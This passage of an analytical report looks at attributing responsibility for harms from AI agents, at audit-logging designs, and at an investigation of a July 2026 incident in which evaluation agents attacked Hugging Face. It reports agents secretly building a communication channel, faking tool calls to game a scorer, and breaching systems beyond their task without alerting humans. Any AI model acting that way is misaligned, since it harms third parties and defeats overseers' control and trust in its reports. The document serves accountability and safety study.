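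The availability of substitutes may affect how people judge responsibility, as well as what the formulas give. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) studies how these judgements depend on how easily someone else could have taken a person's place. A publisher whose skill has 41 copies is extremely easy to replace.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how people judge causal chains that include an AI system. Fifty people in Britain and the United States read a story in which a user tells an AI to make money and the AI does so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI at 80.4 as a cause and the user at 42.2. They also rated the AI higher on blame (78.4 against 45) and on how well it could have foreseen the outcome (67.9 against 38.1).

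About 160 other people then read one of three versions of the story, which differed in how much the AI decided for itself.

| Version | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User sets the goal and tells the AI to hack | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User sets the goal, AI decides to hack | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI sets the goal and decides to hack | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

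When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the harm would have been about as likely without the user as without the AI. They still rated the user almost 20 points higher than the AI on causation and nearly 40 points higher on blame. A formula that uses only the effects of removing each contributor can't reproduce this difference, because it would treat the user and the AI alike, as in the chain of three. Carro and Lagnado think people considered the AI's lack of autonomy. But autonomy doesn't fully explain the difference, because letting the AI choose the goal as well as the means didn't significantly change the causal ratings.

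In later studies with the roles swapped, the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. Participants consistently judged the human more causal than the AI, even when both performed the same action. When the story included the AI's developer, participants rated the developer as highly causal and the user as less causal than before, but their ratings of the AI did not fall. When the story split the AI into a language model and an agentic component, participants rated the agentic component as more causal.

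C's employee, who asked for a tidy-up and left the method to the agent, is in much the same position as the user in the middle version. These results suggest that most people would see C's agent as the main cause and might blame the employee less once they knew about A. But the stories all concern a deliberate crime and spell out what each participant did. None has a counterpart to B, which supplied the method to a company it had never dealt with. It is therefore hard to predict how a jury would see B.

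### What the investigator must already have

All of these measures start from a list of contributors. Shapley shares divide the whole avoidable harm among those on the list, so a missing contributor's share goes to the others. If A, B and C's agent form a chain, each has a share of 1/3. An investigator who didn't know about A would give B and C's agent 1/2 each, and couldn't tell from the calculation that a contributor was missing.

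The measures also require the investigator to run the interventions. Ten contributors form 1,023 possible groups, so replaying each one 100 times would take 102,300 runs. Sampling the orders at random can reduce this considerably if approximate shares are enough. Sardianos and colleagues warn that if a model is behind a company's interface, unannounced updates may make the effects impossible to estimate.

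Suppressing a past training run is harder than suppressing an agent, because the investigator has to decide what would have taken its place. With the rates from Dang and colleagues' plan-only test, v for A's fine-tuning is 0.343 if B would otherwise have used the original model, but 0.191 if B would have distilled a harmless teacher. Only evidence about B's plans at the time could show which comparison is right.

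The investigator doesn't need to retrain a student for every group of contributors, because A's fine-tuning could affect C only through the text of B's file. Suppose, as before, that C's agent deletes the accounts in 90% of replays with the original file and 10% without its deletion instruction, and that control students, trained without A's influence, prescribe deletion 80% of the time (all invented numbers). Without A's fine-tuning, the probability of loss would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. So v is 0.90 − 0.74 = 0.16 for A's fine-tuning, 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 for the file, and also 0.80 for both together. If the harm is divided between these two alone, A's share is ½(0.16) + ½(0.80 − 0.80) = 0.08 and the file's is 0.72.

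The investigator still needs control students to get the 80% figure. If B has discarded what the investigator needs to train them, the investigator can measure the file's effect on C's agent but can only guess at A's share.

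## Records that must exist before an incident

Replays and control students both depend on material saved before anyone expects an investigation. C can't back up its database after the deletions, and B can't recover the plans its filter threw away unless it kept a copy. Most companies keep some logs, but mainly to help engineers find faults and slow steps, and such logs are often poor evidence about who caused a harm.

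### Why ordinary logs fall short

Many logs leave out the details that matter most. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions but omits that a policy check blocked the first version of the email, that the agent rewrote it, and that a person approved the second version. An investigator therefore can't tell whether the agent followed the rules or got round them. A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If C requires approval before any deletion but its log has no field for approvals, an investigator can't tell whether the agent complied, even with several thousand deletions on record.

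A more serious problem is that the system under investigation usually writes the log. C controls the machine that holds its log and has a reason to hide how careless it was about backups. Sardianos and colleagues designed HANSARD on the assumption that "the record is produced by the suspects". They consider three threats: an outsider who plants instructions in text the agent reads, an agent that expects an investigation and gives misleading reasons for its actions, and a recorder that omits, reorders or invents entries.

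The usual protection against tampering is a hash chain. Each entry eₙ gets a hash that also depends on the previous entry's hash, for example hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ). Anyone who alters an old entry changes every later hash, which then no longer matches copies that other people hold. But a hash chain protects only the entries that the recorder wrote, so it is still valid if the recorder never wrote down a deletion.

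Each organisation's logs also cover only its own systems. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviews about 80 sources on how companies identify agents. It finds no deployed protocol that can prove which person authorised an action once a task has passed through three or four agents, and no standard for matching logs from different organisations. In one survey it cites, only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility of communication between agents.

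Better delegation records would not connect B to C, because B never asked C's agent to do anything. C installed a file, and the file influenced an agent acting entirely on C's authority. Most work on agent identity traces who gave permission, not where a behaviour came from.

### The HANSARD design

Sardianos and colleagues call HANSARD an architecture rather than a system, and they report no tests of it. It would work as follows.

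1. Before the agents start work, the company that deploys them signs and publishes a readiness profile. The profile lists the channels that the company will record, the known channels that it won't, the data it will save for replays, and how long it will keep everything. An investigator can then tell evidence that the company lost from evidence that it never promised to collect.
2. Separate programs, called witnesses, record every call to a model, every tool call, every message between agents, every write to memory and every delegation of a task. The agents can't act without passing through these five points. The witnesses keep their signing keys in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that even the machine's owner can't read.
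3. Each witness numbers the entries on each channel and links them in a hash chain.
4. The witnesses continuously publish a short hash that stands for all their entries so far, in a public log that nobody can rewrite.
5. For replays, the system saves the random seed, the sampling settings, a hash of the model version and every tool response.

Suppose C's agent makes 3,000 delete calls and someone at C later removes number 1,204. The gap in the numbers reveals the removal. If that person also renumbers the later entries, their hashes no longer match the published ones. A dishonest witness could still fail to record a call. Sardianos and colleagues accept that no design can prevent this within one organisation, so they compare records held by different organisations. If another company hosted C's database, for example, its records might show 3,000 deletions where C's showed 2,999.

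HANSARD also keeps an agent's statements about its own reasoning, but never treats them as evidence of a cause. If C's agent wrote "I am deleting these accounts because the skill file says so", an investigator would still have to test that claim by replaying the run without the file. This rule is sensible because the reasons language models give don't reliably match what determined their behaviour.

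Every finding then receives a tier, which limits what an investigator may claim.

| Tier | Evidence | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account pieced together from correlations in a log | A hypothesis only |
| E1 | A sealed record from one witness, with proof that it is intact and complete | What the record contains, and advice on repairs |
| E2 | The same, plus replays with a stated margin of error | What caused the harm |
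| E3 | The same, confirmed by independent witnesses in separate organisations | Which person or organisation stands behind the cause |

The company's preparations before an incident set the highest tier an investigator can reach, and no later work can raise it. Without a sealed recording, every finding stays at E0. Recorded channels and saved replay data make E1 and E2 possible, and E3 also requires standing agreements with other organisations.

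C made no such preparations, so even hundreds of careful replays would leave it at E0. This seems too strict for an accident where nobody tampered with anything. A replay from an unsealed log can still show C that the skill file was dangerous, and C should act on that. The rule makes more sense when C wants to accuse B, because C could have edited the log it relies on. With sealed records of its own, C could reach E2 and claim that the file caused the loss. It would still need independent confirmation, perhaps from the registry, to name B.

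Sardianos and colleagues list several weaknesses, and consider the largest to be that nobody has established when a replay is a valid substitute for the original run. They would withhold E2 altogether if a provider's unannounced updates made replays unreliable. A witness records only what passes through it, so an agent that acts or communicates through an unrecorded channel leaves no gap in the numbers. Organisations would need a common format before they could combine their records. A live alarm based on the synergy residual could go off constantly in systems with duplicate agents.

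### Other ways of recording a running agent

Nian and colleagues have tested more of their proposal than Sardianos and colleagues have of theirs. Nian's group wants a record to show what happened, in what context, whether the agent complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Their program, Aegis, intercepts each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. It also writes a signed, hash-chained entry with the full arguments, the output and the decision.

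Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set, wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call. It records the agent that made each call but only part of the chain of agents and components that led to it, so its entry for C's deletions might omit B's file.

One method lets an investigator attribute text to agents without a log. Each agent's model leaves a faint statistical pattern in its choice of words, and someone with the key can use it to work out which agent wrote which part of a joint text. In tests with groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed every agent's identity, it attributed 21–24% correctly, compared with at most about 4% for other methods.

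Nian and colleagues have weaker evidence that current systems are hard to audit. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, but most concerned tools that accept unchecked input, so they are weak evidence about the quality of a project's logs. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the scan is only a proxy, that they built all the tools they tested, and that they have not audited any deployed system from start to finish.

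Agent-BOM comes closer to what C needs, because it connects skills to actions. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the bill of materials, a list of a program's components, into a graph with two layers. One layer contains the models, prompts, tools, skill files and stored memories that an agent can use. The other contains what happened in a run: the goal, context, reasoning, decisions and actions. Links between the layers record, for example, that the agent loaded a particular skill before making a tool call. An investigator picks a suspicious point in the graph, follows the links back to its source and forward to its effects, and checks the path against written rules.

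Li and colleagues built a plugin for OpenClaw and tried it on four attacks they had staged. In one, a skill presented as a weather tool also read private files and sent them elsewhere. The graph connected the installed skill, the request that triggered it and the stolen data. In another, an agent stored a deletion command in memory as a maintenance rule and carried it out in a later session. These examples show what such a graph can contain, but the researchers give no error rates, and they already knew how each attack worked. The graph would also be incomplete if the agent's software didn't expose how it assembled its context or used its memory.

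Agent-BOM places an agent's stated reasoning on the path from context to action, whereas HANSARD records it without causal links. Agent-BOM's approach is probably more useful for deciding where to investigate. But a path through the graph shows only that the agent read the file before deleting the accounts. Investigators would need supporting evidence from a replay before they could call the file a cause.

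(*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) takes a narrower approach, in which the system issues a certificate for each action at the moment of decision.)

Agent identity systems may not show that an agent has installed a new skill. Otsuka and colleagues describe certificates that prove which running program is making a request, and report that the company Block uses a set of standards for such certificates in production. These certificates don't cover the model's weights, its instructions or what it will do next. One proposal puts a hash of the model's parameters and software version into the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. That would detect a replaced model, but C's agent could install B's skill file without changing the model's parameters, and its identity might remain valid.

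### Finding the account behind an agent

Sometimes the victim of an agent doesn't know who runs it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find out when the agent uses a model hosted by a vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The vendor can see which account makes each model call, and the victim sees what the agent does in the world, but neither sees both.

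An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive marker in something the agent will read, for example an invented reference code in a support message. When the agent passes the message to its model, the code enters the vendor's log. The body then gives the vendor the code and a narrow time window, and the vendor searches the sessions active at that time.

Exact codes work well if the operator isn't trying to hide. In the tests, the search found every code placed in a conversation, but software that summarises or cleans up web pages removed some codes before they reached the model. An operator who wants to hide can have all incoming text rewritten to remove the codes. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use properties of the content, such as a caller's mood, a topic or a page's layout. Each property is common, but a secret combination of them may be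 rare. The table shows tests with five such properties. A session counted as a match if the vendor's classifier found at least three of them in conversations, or at least four in the other settings.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Found after general rephrasing | Found after rewriting aimed at the properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
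| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

False matches are a serious problem at a vendor's scale. If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active in the time window, a rate of 1.5% would produce 150 false matches. With nine properties and a threshold of six, the rate falls to 0.2%, or 20 matches, but the search finds only 79% of the marked conversations. So Chocron and colleagues treat the result as a list of candidates for human review. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

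The method works only if the vendor is honest and has kept its logs, and it can't find an agent if the operator runs the model on the operator's own machines. It also needs a marker in the agent's input. A long, unusual passage that the agent has already read could be the marker, but otherwise someone must get one to the agent while it is still active. Even a perfect match identifies only the operator's account. In the hypothetical case, that account is C's, and everyone already knows that C's agent deleted the records.

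### Training leaves no entry in these records

All five of HANSARD's capture points concern agents that are already running, so the log has no event for a skill passed on by distillation. When B ran A's model on harmless tasks, witnesses at B would have recorded the model calls and the harmless tool calls. They would have recorded nothing when B filtered the plans and trained a student on the rest. The student would later appear in the log as a new model version, with no link to A's model.

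*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes records that would cover this period. A company would log which base model it chose and its source, which dataset and version it used for fine-tuning, who approved the data, how the model performed in tests, and who released it. The entries would be in time order and tamper-evident, and shared identifiers would let one company's trail refer to another's. The paper comes with an open-source Python library for adding such records to existing training software. As Nian and colleagues note, this trail records the life of a model and not an agent's tool calls, so it would complement a system like HANSARD.

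With such a trail, B's entry for the fine-tuning data should name A's model as the source. But B would write the entry, and could describe the data as "synthetic task plans" without naming the model that produced them.

A digital signature makes B answerable for its description. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that developers sign statements about a model's data, code, settings and training run, and bind them to a hash of the finished model file. Before another company uses the model, an automatic gate checks the signatures and admits, quarantines or blocks the file. A valid signature would prove that B made these statements about this exact model, but not that they were true. Tan and colleagues have so far only planned their evaluation, and acknowledge that the scheme depends on wide adoption and can't rule out hidden behaviour in the model.

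*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests publishing hashes of the training data before training begins, so that a developer can't change its account afterwards. B's hashes would have to cover the plans that the filter discarded. A hash can show that a saved copy is genuine, but it can't recover data that B has deleted.

Other proposals try to verify the training itself. In proof-of-learning, the developer saves intermediate checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier repeats parts of the training to see whether the results match. *SciCheck* (2026) cites later work showing that someone can forge records that pass this check with less computation than honest training requires. Thakur and Khoury point out that the method also doesn't work for a model whose developer saved no such records.

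*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The proofs could show which batches and weight updates a training run used. *Atlas* (2025) uses trusted hardware to record a model's history, but leaves training spread over many machines to future work. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) has a trusted authority check a claimed ancestry against checkpoints certified by a model platform. That would prevent B from submitting a false starting model, but the authority may still be unable to confirm which dataset B used.

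Evidence of actual use is patchy. A review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), finds that research is moving from editable logs to records that outsiders can verify cryptographically. Documentation for public models is much less advanced. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that bills of materials generated for models on Hugging Face, the largest public catalogue of models, always included the required fields but often had little or no information specific to AI, such as limitations and meaningful descriptions. A bill of materials for B's student could therefore be formally complete without mentioning A. OLMo's detailed public records show that much fuller documentation is possible.

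A complete and truthful training record would establish that B trained its student on the outputs of A's model, which a lineage test can't establish with certainty. Tracing the tendency itself would still require training control students. That would be possible only if B had kept the starting model, all the plans, the filter and the training settings, and A had kept its own model and training examples. HANSARD's tiers are based on replays of recorded runs, so they don't cover how to rank such an experiment.

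### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Companies can reasonably object to the cost of all this. Sardianos and colleagues don't know whether HANSARD would be affordable at the scale of a working business. Nian and colleagues argue that their overhead of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call is negligible next to the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. That is a good answer for tool calls, but it doesn't cover storage, replays or HANSARD's other four capture points. Replays are probably the largest expense, since Shen and colleagues needed hundreds for each failed run. But a company pays for replays only after an incident, although it has to save the data for them from every run.

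Cost is hardly an excuse for failing to keep records of a small distillation. If A's model writes 400 plans of about ten words each, as the teachers in the deletion experiment did, its complete unfiltered output is about 4,000 words, which B could keep indefinitely at almost no cost. Saving everything that went into a large model's pre-training would cost far more.

Strict requirements can also leave fewer agents on record. Otsuka and colleagues warn that if a company blocks every agent without official credentials, employees may move useful agents to unapproved channels, where nobody logs anything. Small developers may be unable to afford the necessary systems. Lowering the requirements would let in less trustworthy agents, and Otsuka and colleagues see no clean solution.

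Privacy is harder to reconcile with good evidence. A full record of what C's agent read would contain the names, orders and login dates of thousands of customers. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, redacting or encrypting personal details, and storing hashes in place of some content. They admit that nobody has shown which of these methods would leave a record good enough for an audit. Otsuka and colleagues think the conflict is more fundamental, because investigators need to connect events across agents and over time, while privacy requires that nobody can connect them. They know of no framework that meets both requirements.

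As a compromise, HANSARD keeps the hashes for years and the content for a shorter time. This limits how much personal data a company holds, but C can't recover deleted content from the hashes. Sardianos and colleagues consider the EU's six-month legal minimum short compared with how long lawsuits take. In the hypothetical case, A did its fine-tuning about a year before the loss. It would make sense to keep training records, which in this case contain no customer data, for much longer than logs of customer accounts.

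A will probably object that its model and training examples are trade secrets. HANSARD's published hashes partly address this, because under legal process A could disclose a single entry and prove that it belonged to the original log without revealing the other entries or the model. Zero-knowledge proofs could similarly confirm facts about training data without revealing the data. Chocron and colleagues have the vendor run the search internally, so the people who request it never see unrelated customers' sessions.

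An investigator must run A's model on new tasks to find out how readily it deletes things, but none of these methods lets an outsider do that. A could run the tests and report the results, but it would then be producing the evidence against itself. An independent examiner with confidential access to the model would be better, provided A had kept the version B used.

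## What investigators could establish about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Outside examiners got confidential access to an AI company's records in July and August 2026, after agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the public catalogue of models. OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires each agent to exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

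Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing these events for their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report.

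### Connecting the attack to OpenAI

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it only as a customer, to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Four days later, while investigating an alert about its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. Its investigation had also found the same account and the network name of OpenAI's package store.

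This is the firmest attribution in the case, and investigators didn't have to interpret what the agents were thinking to make it. They could make it because two organisations held separate records of the same events, which HANSARD's highest evidence tier also requires.

### Which records the investigators had

OpenAI supplied the records of what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues could ask for more data but couldn't retrieve it themselves. On their first two visits, they worked with up to 285 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion.

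To find out how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of these concerned Hugging Face, and they could find the writer of only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided the transcripts that matched a simple search for the board, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely agent.

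Any investigator could use this test, and without it the published account might have rested on less than a third of the evidence. But the test can't detect messages sent elsewhere, because the samples came from the board. Agents also used other channels, though the investigators think these carried only a small minority of the relevant messages.

The transcripts did not record when each action happened. Wijk and colleagues estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a test on known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, which could reverse the order of two discoveries.

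Some agents had also tampered with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had faked a tool call, so the record showed a false command or result. These were small, obvious tests of a method for fooling the benchmark's automatic scorer. Subtler fakes could have gone unnoticed, and an early search for deception had missed even these.

The investigators couldn't read 1,300 transcripts themselves in six days, as many were millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no case of it lying to them, but they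 aren't confident that they would have noticed.

### Who began a method and who copied it

The agents gave themselves names on the board, and the investigators matched the names to transcripts. The investigators could then often see one agent write a message and another read it and change what it was doing.

| Method | Earliest known agent | How it spread | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main message board | PHASEONE10841, 8 July | Other agents came across it in the package store | How far the idea came from training |
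| Personal mailboxes | AIC71C, 9 July | 23619E invented them again about five hours later, and others followed | Which later agents copied and which reinvented |
| Faked tool calls | At least three agents, before GSTX | GSTX posted reusable code on 9 July | Why nobody took up the earlier versions |
| First access to data on Hugging Face's servers | 38148c, 11 July | CURRENT reproduced the method and posted it | Whether another agent would soon have found it |

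The mailboxes are the best evidence for telling invention from copying. No agent ever used AIC71C's mailbox. When 23619E made one, it reasoned that it might be introducing a new convention, so it probably hadn't seen AIC71C's. The earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found came some eight hours later, when another agent inspected a newly made mailbox and wrote that it would use the same convention.

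The first agent to discover a method may have had no influence on the others. At least three agents apparently faked a tool call before GSTX did, but they don't seem to have posted easy-to-use code, and one of them stopped running about 22 seconds after it succeeded. After GSTX shared its code, several agents reproduced the method and one extended it. An investigator who looked only for the inventor would have missed the agent that made the method common. (Wijk and colleagues add that their estimated times may have the order wrong.)

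Responsibility for starting the attack is spread across a chain of messages from several agents. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. The next day, 38148c found some and posted them, probably on an assignment from MARB051. After 38148c's discovery on 11 July and CURRENT's post, MARB051 sent an alert and hundreds of agents switched to the attack. The board's most prominent organiser, a different agent that had taken over PHASEONE10841's work, was not a main coordinator of the attack, though it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

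Methods also passed between models. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent reproduced a technique that, according to OpenAI's account, an agent running on an unreleased research model had used first. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found code and key material that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access to the store.

The two reports are hard to combine because OpenAI doesn't name the agents. It says an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 on 10 July. Judging by the time, this must be 38148c, but Wijk and colleagues mention only two working credentials. OpenAI dates the first message on the rebuilt package store to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date the main board's first message to about 23:00. Both may be right. PHASEONE10841 had discovered how to create folders there about seven hours before it used one to ask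 for help, so OpenAI's time could be that of a test folder.

None of this shows what would have happened without a particular agent. OpenAI had locked away the research model after the incident, so the investigators couldn't rerun a step without 38148c's message. They had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how much each message changed its reader's behaviour, but those ratings are a model's interpretation of a transcript.

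### What the agents wanted

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the benchmark. OpenAI's technical report gives much the same explanation, but Wijk and colleagues think most agents cared more about how the scorer worked than about the answers.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as wanting the scorer's code, information about it or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts, with many labeled as wanting both. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

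A better reason to believe them is that the agents already had the answers. Within hours of opening the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they didn't rely on this method. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. The attack therefore seems to have resulted largely from a mistaken belief about the test.

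All of this relies on the agents' written reasoning, which HANSARD would not accept as evidence of a cause. But the investigators looked for agents that falsified their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, although many wanted to falsify their tool calls.

It is clearer that the agents knew they were exceeding their task. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Only three to six considered alerting a human, and none did.

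### Does it mean much to single out one agent?

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents on the same model differ in their task, their budget, what they have read and the random choices made as they run. If 38148c had never run, another copy could well have found a way in. Agents on the board repeatedly invented the same things independently, and over 90% of the 533 that had been there for at least four hours before the attack joined it. With this much redundancy, most individual agents would bear a tiny share of responsibility.

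Identifying agents still helps to establish which credentials leaked, who received them, and which message turned a search into an attack. It also shows where copies behaved differently. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a commenter asked for its name so that people could honour it. But the refusal is weak evidence of a lasting difference from its peers, because the agent had no weights of its own. Only repeated replays could show whether it refused because of something it had read or by chance.

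For most purposes, it makes more sense to ask why so many copies behaved this way, and the evidence points to decisions made at OpenAI.

OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, and agents built a new one within days. The research model had trained while agents were using the earlier board. OpenAI believes that practice with an official tool for working with other agents also taught its models to improvise their own communication channels. In one training run that contributed to the research model, serious unauthorised communication rose sharply. Training had also rewarded some cheating, such as an agent copying a hidden program it was supposed to recreate. If OpenAI is right, the habit was in the models' weights, so deleting the messages did not remove it. However, the rise doesn't show which training episodes caused it, and OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without those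 episodes.

**Evaluation design.** ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had solved. Some of these are probably impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among these 198. Agents allowed to reason more were also more likely to join the board. These two effects are hard to separate, because an agent stuck on an impossible task has reason to keep going. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In later tests, the system prompt and software OpenAI uses for customers could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

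An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents using the package store as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity then made the store unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI repaired some of the weaknesses and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. Its report says that incident-response leaders did not understand how significant the board was at that time. These events are the strongest evidence about human responsibility, because people had information about the danger and could have stopped the runs.

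### Who accepted responsibility, and what critics dispute

OpenAI accepts that its agents carried out the attack. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that required several unusual conditions at once. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts more weight on the warnings that OpenAI failed to act on. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Those incidents make it harder to accept that the behaviour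 was an outlier, even if an attack on this scale was new.

Critics also objected to the terms of the outside investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all their transcripts date from 7 July or later. The terms also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. Of the two reports, therefore, only OpenAI's own examines its staff's decisions.

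OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note, but they admit that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgement calls. One LessWrong commenter blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and said investigators should have, by law if necessary, the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents.

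It is also unclear how far the research model's habits have spread to other models. Wijk and colleagues could not examine whether it had influenced released models, for example by generating their training data. OpenAI stopped training and running models derived from it on 25 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records OpenAI's statement that Astra, its next model, was not involved. According to the technical report, the internal model behind the 19 July activity belonged to Astra's family but had different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. That difference is reassuring only if the habits arose in post-training. To find out, outside investigators would need to run the models involved and analyse their training data, and METR wants them to have that access.

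## Which people and companies have to answer for the harm

OpenAI accepted that its agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. In the hypothetical case, A, B and C would each have reason to deny responsibility, so anyone who wanted compensation would probably have to sue.

### From a cause to a debt

In a typical negligence claim, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable loss of a kind the law compensates. Under strict liability, which covers many defective products, the claimant doesn't have to show that the defendant was careless.

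Civil courts usually ask whether each point is more likely than not to be true, so a party that raised the risk of a loss may owe nothing for it. In the earlier invented figures, the loss had a probability of 0.90 with A's fine-tuning and 0.74 without it. If the fine-tuning never prevents a loss, the chance that it was needed for a loss that did happen is (0.90 − 0.74)/0.90, or about 18%. This is below 50%, so A would owe nothing. In some drug and chemical cases, American courts have reasoned this way by asking whether exposure more than doubled the risk.

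The same calculation on Dang and colleagues' results gives very different figures depending on the comparison. In the plan-only test, compared with students of a harmless teacher, the deletion teacher accounted for about 54% of destructive choices, which is barely enough. When the agent had only one neutral tool, the figure was about 7% in a comparison with the original model. B gave its agent just two options, so A's lawyers would prefer the second comparison.

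### Whether there is always someone to blame

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that human decisions lie behind every failure blamed on an AI system's autonomy. If an agent deletes a live database, people still defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and awarded the passenger C$812. Medsker and Virmani admit that this case was unusually simple, with one identifiable victim and a single line of causation.

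Even when we can find the human decisions behind a harm, the people who made them may not deserve blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can control and predict it. If the machine changes its own rules by learning, both may be unable to do so, and then nobody meets the conditions for blame. Company A fits this description best of the companies in the hypothetical case.

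The usual reply is that releasing something unpredictable is itself a choice with foreseeable risks. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* discusses *People v. Knoller*, a California case in which a woman's dogs killed a neighbour. The owner did not know this attack would happen, but she walked the dogs unmuzzled through her building despite repeated warnings and about 30 earlier incidents. A jury convicted her of murder and manslaughter. The same argument is much weaker against a company that had no warnings.

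In the problem of many hands, unlike a true responsibility gap, several people may each be a little at fault. B let its agent publish a file without review, and C gave an agent full rights over its database and kept no recent backup. Better records would help divide responsibility between B and C, but they would not close a true gap, since even a complete account of A's training wouldn't make the loss any more foreseeable to A.

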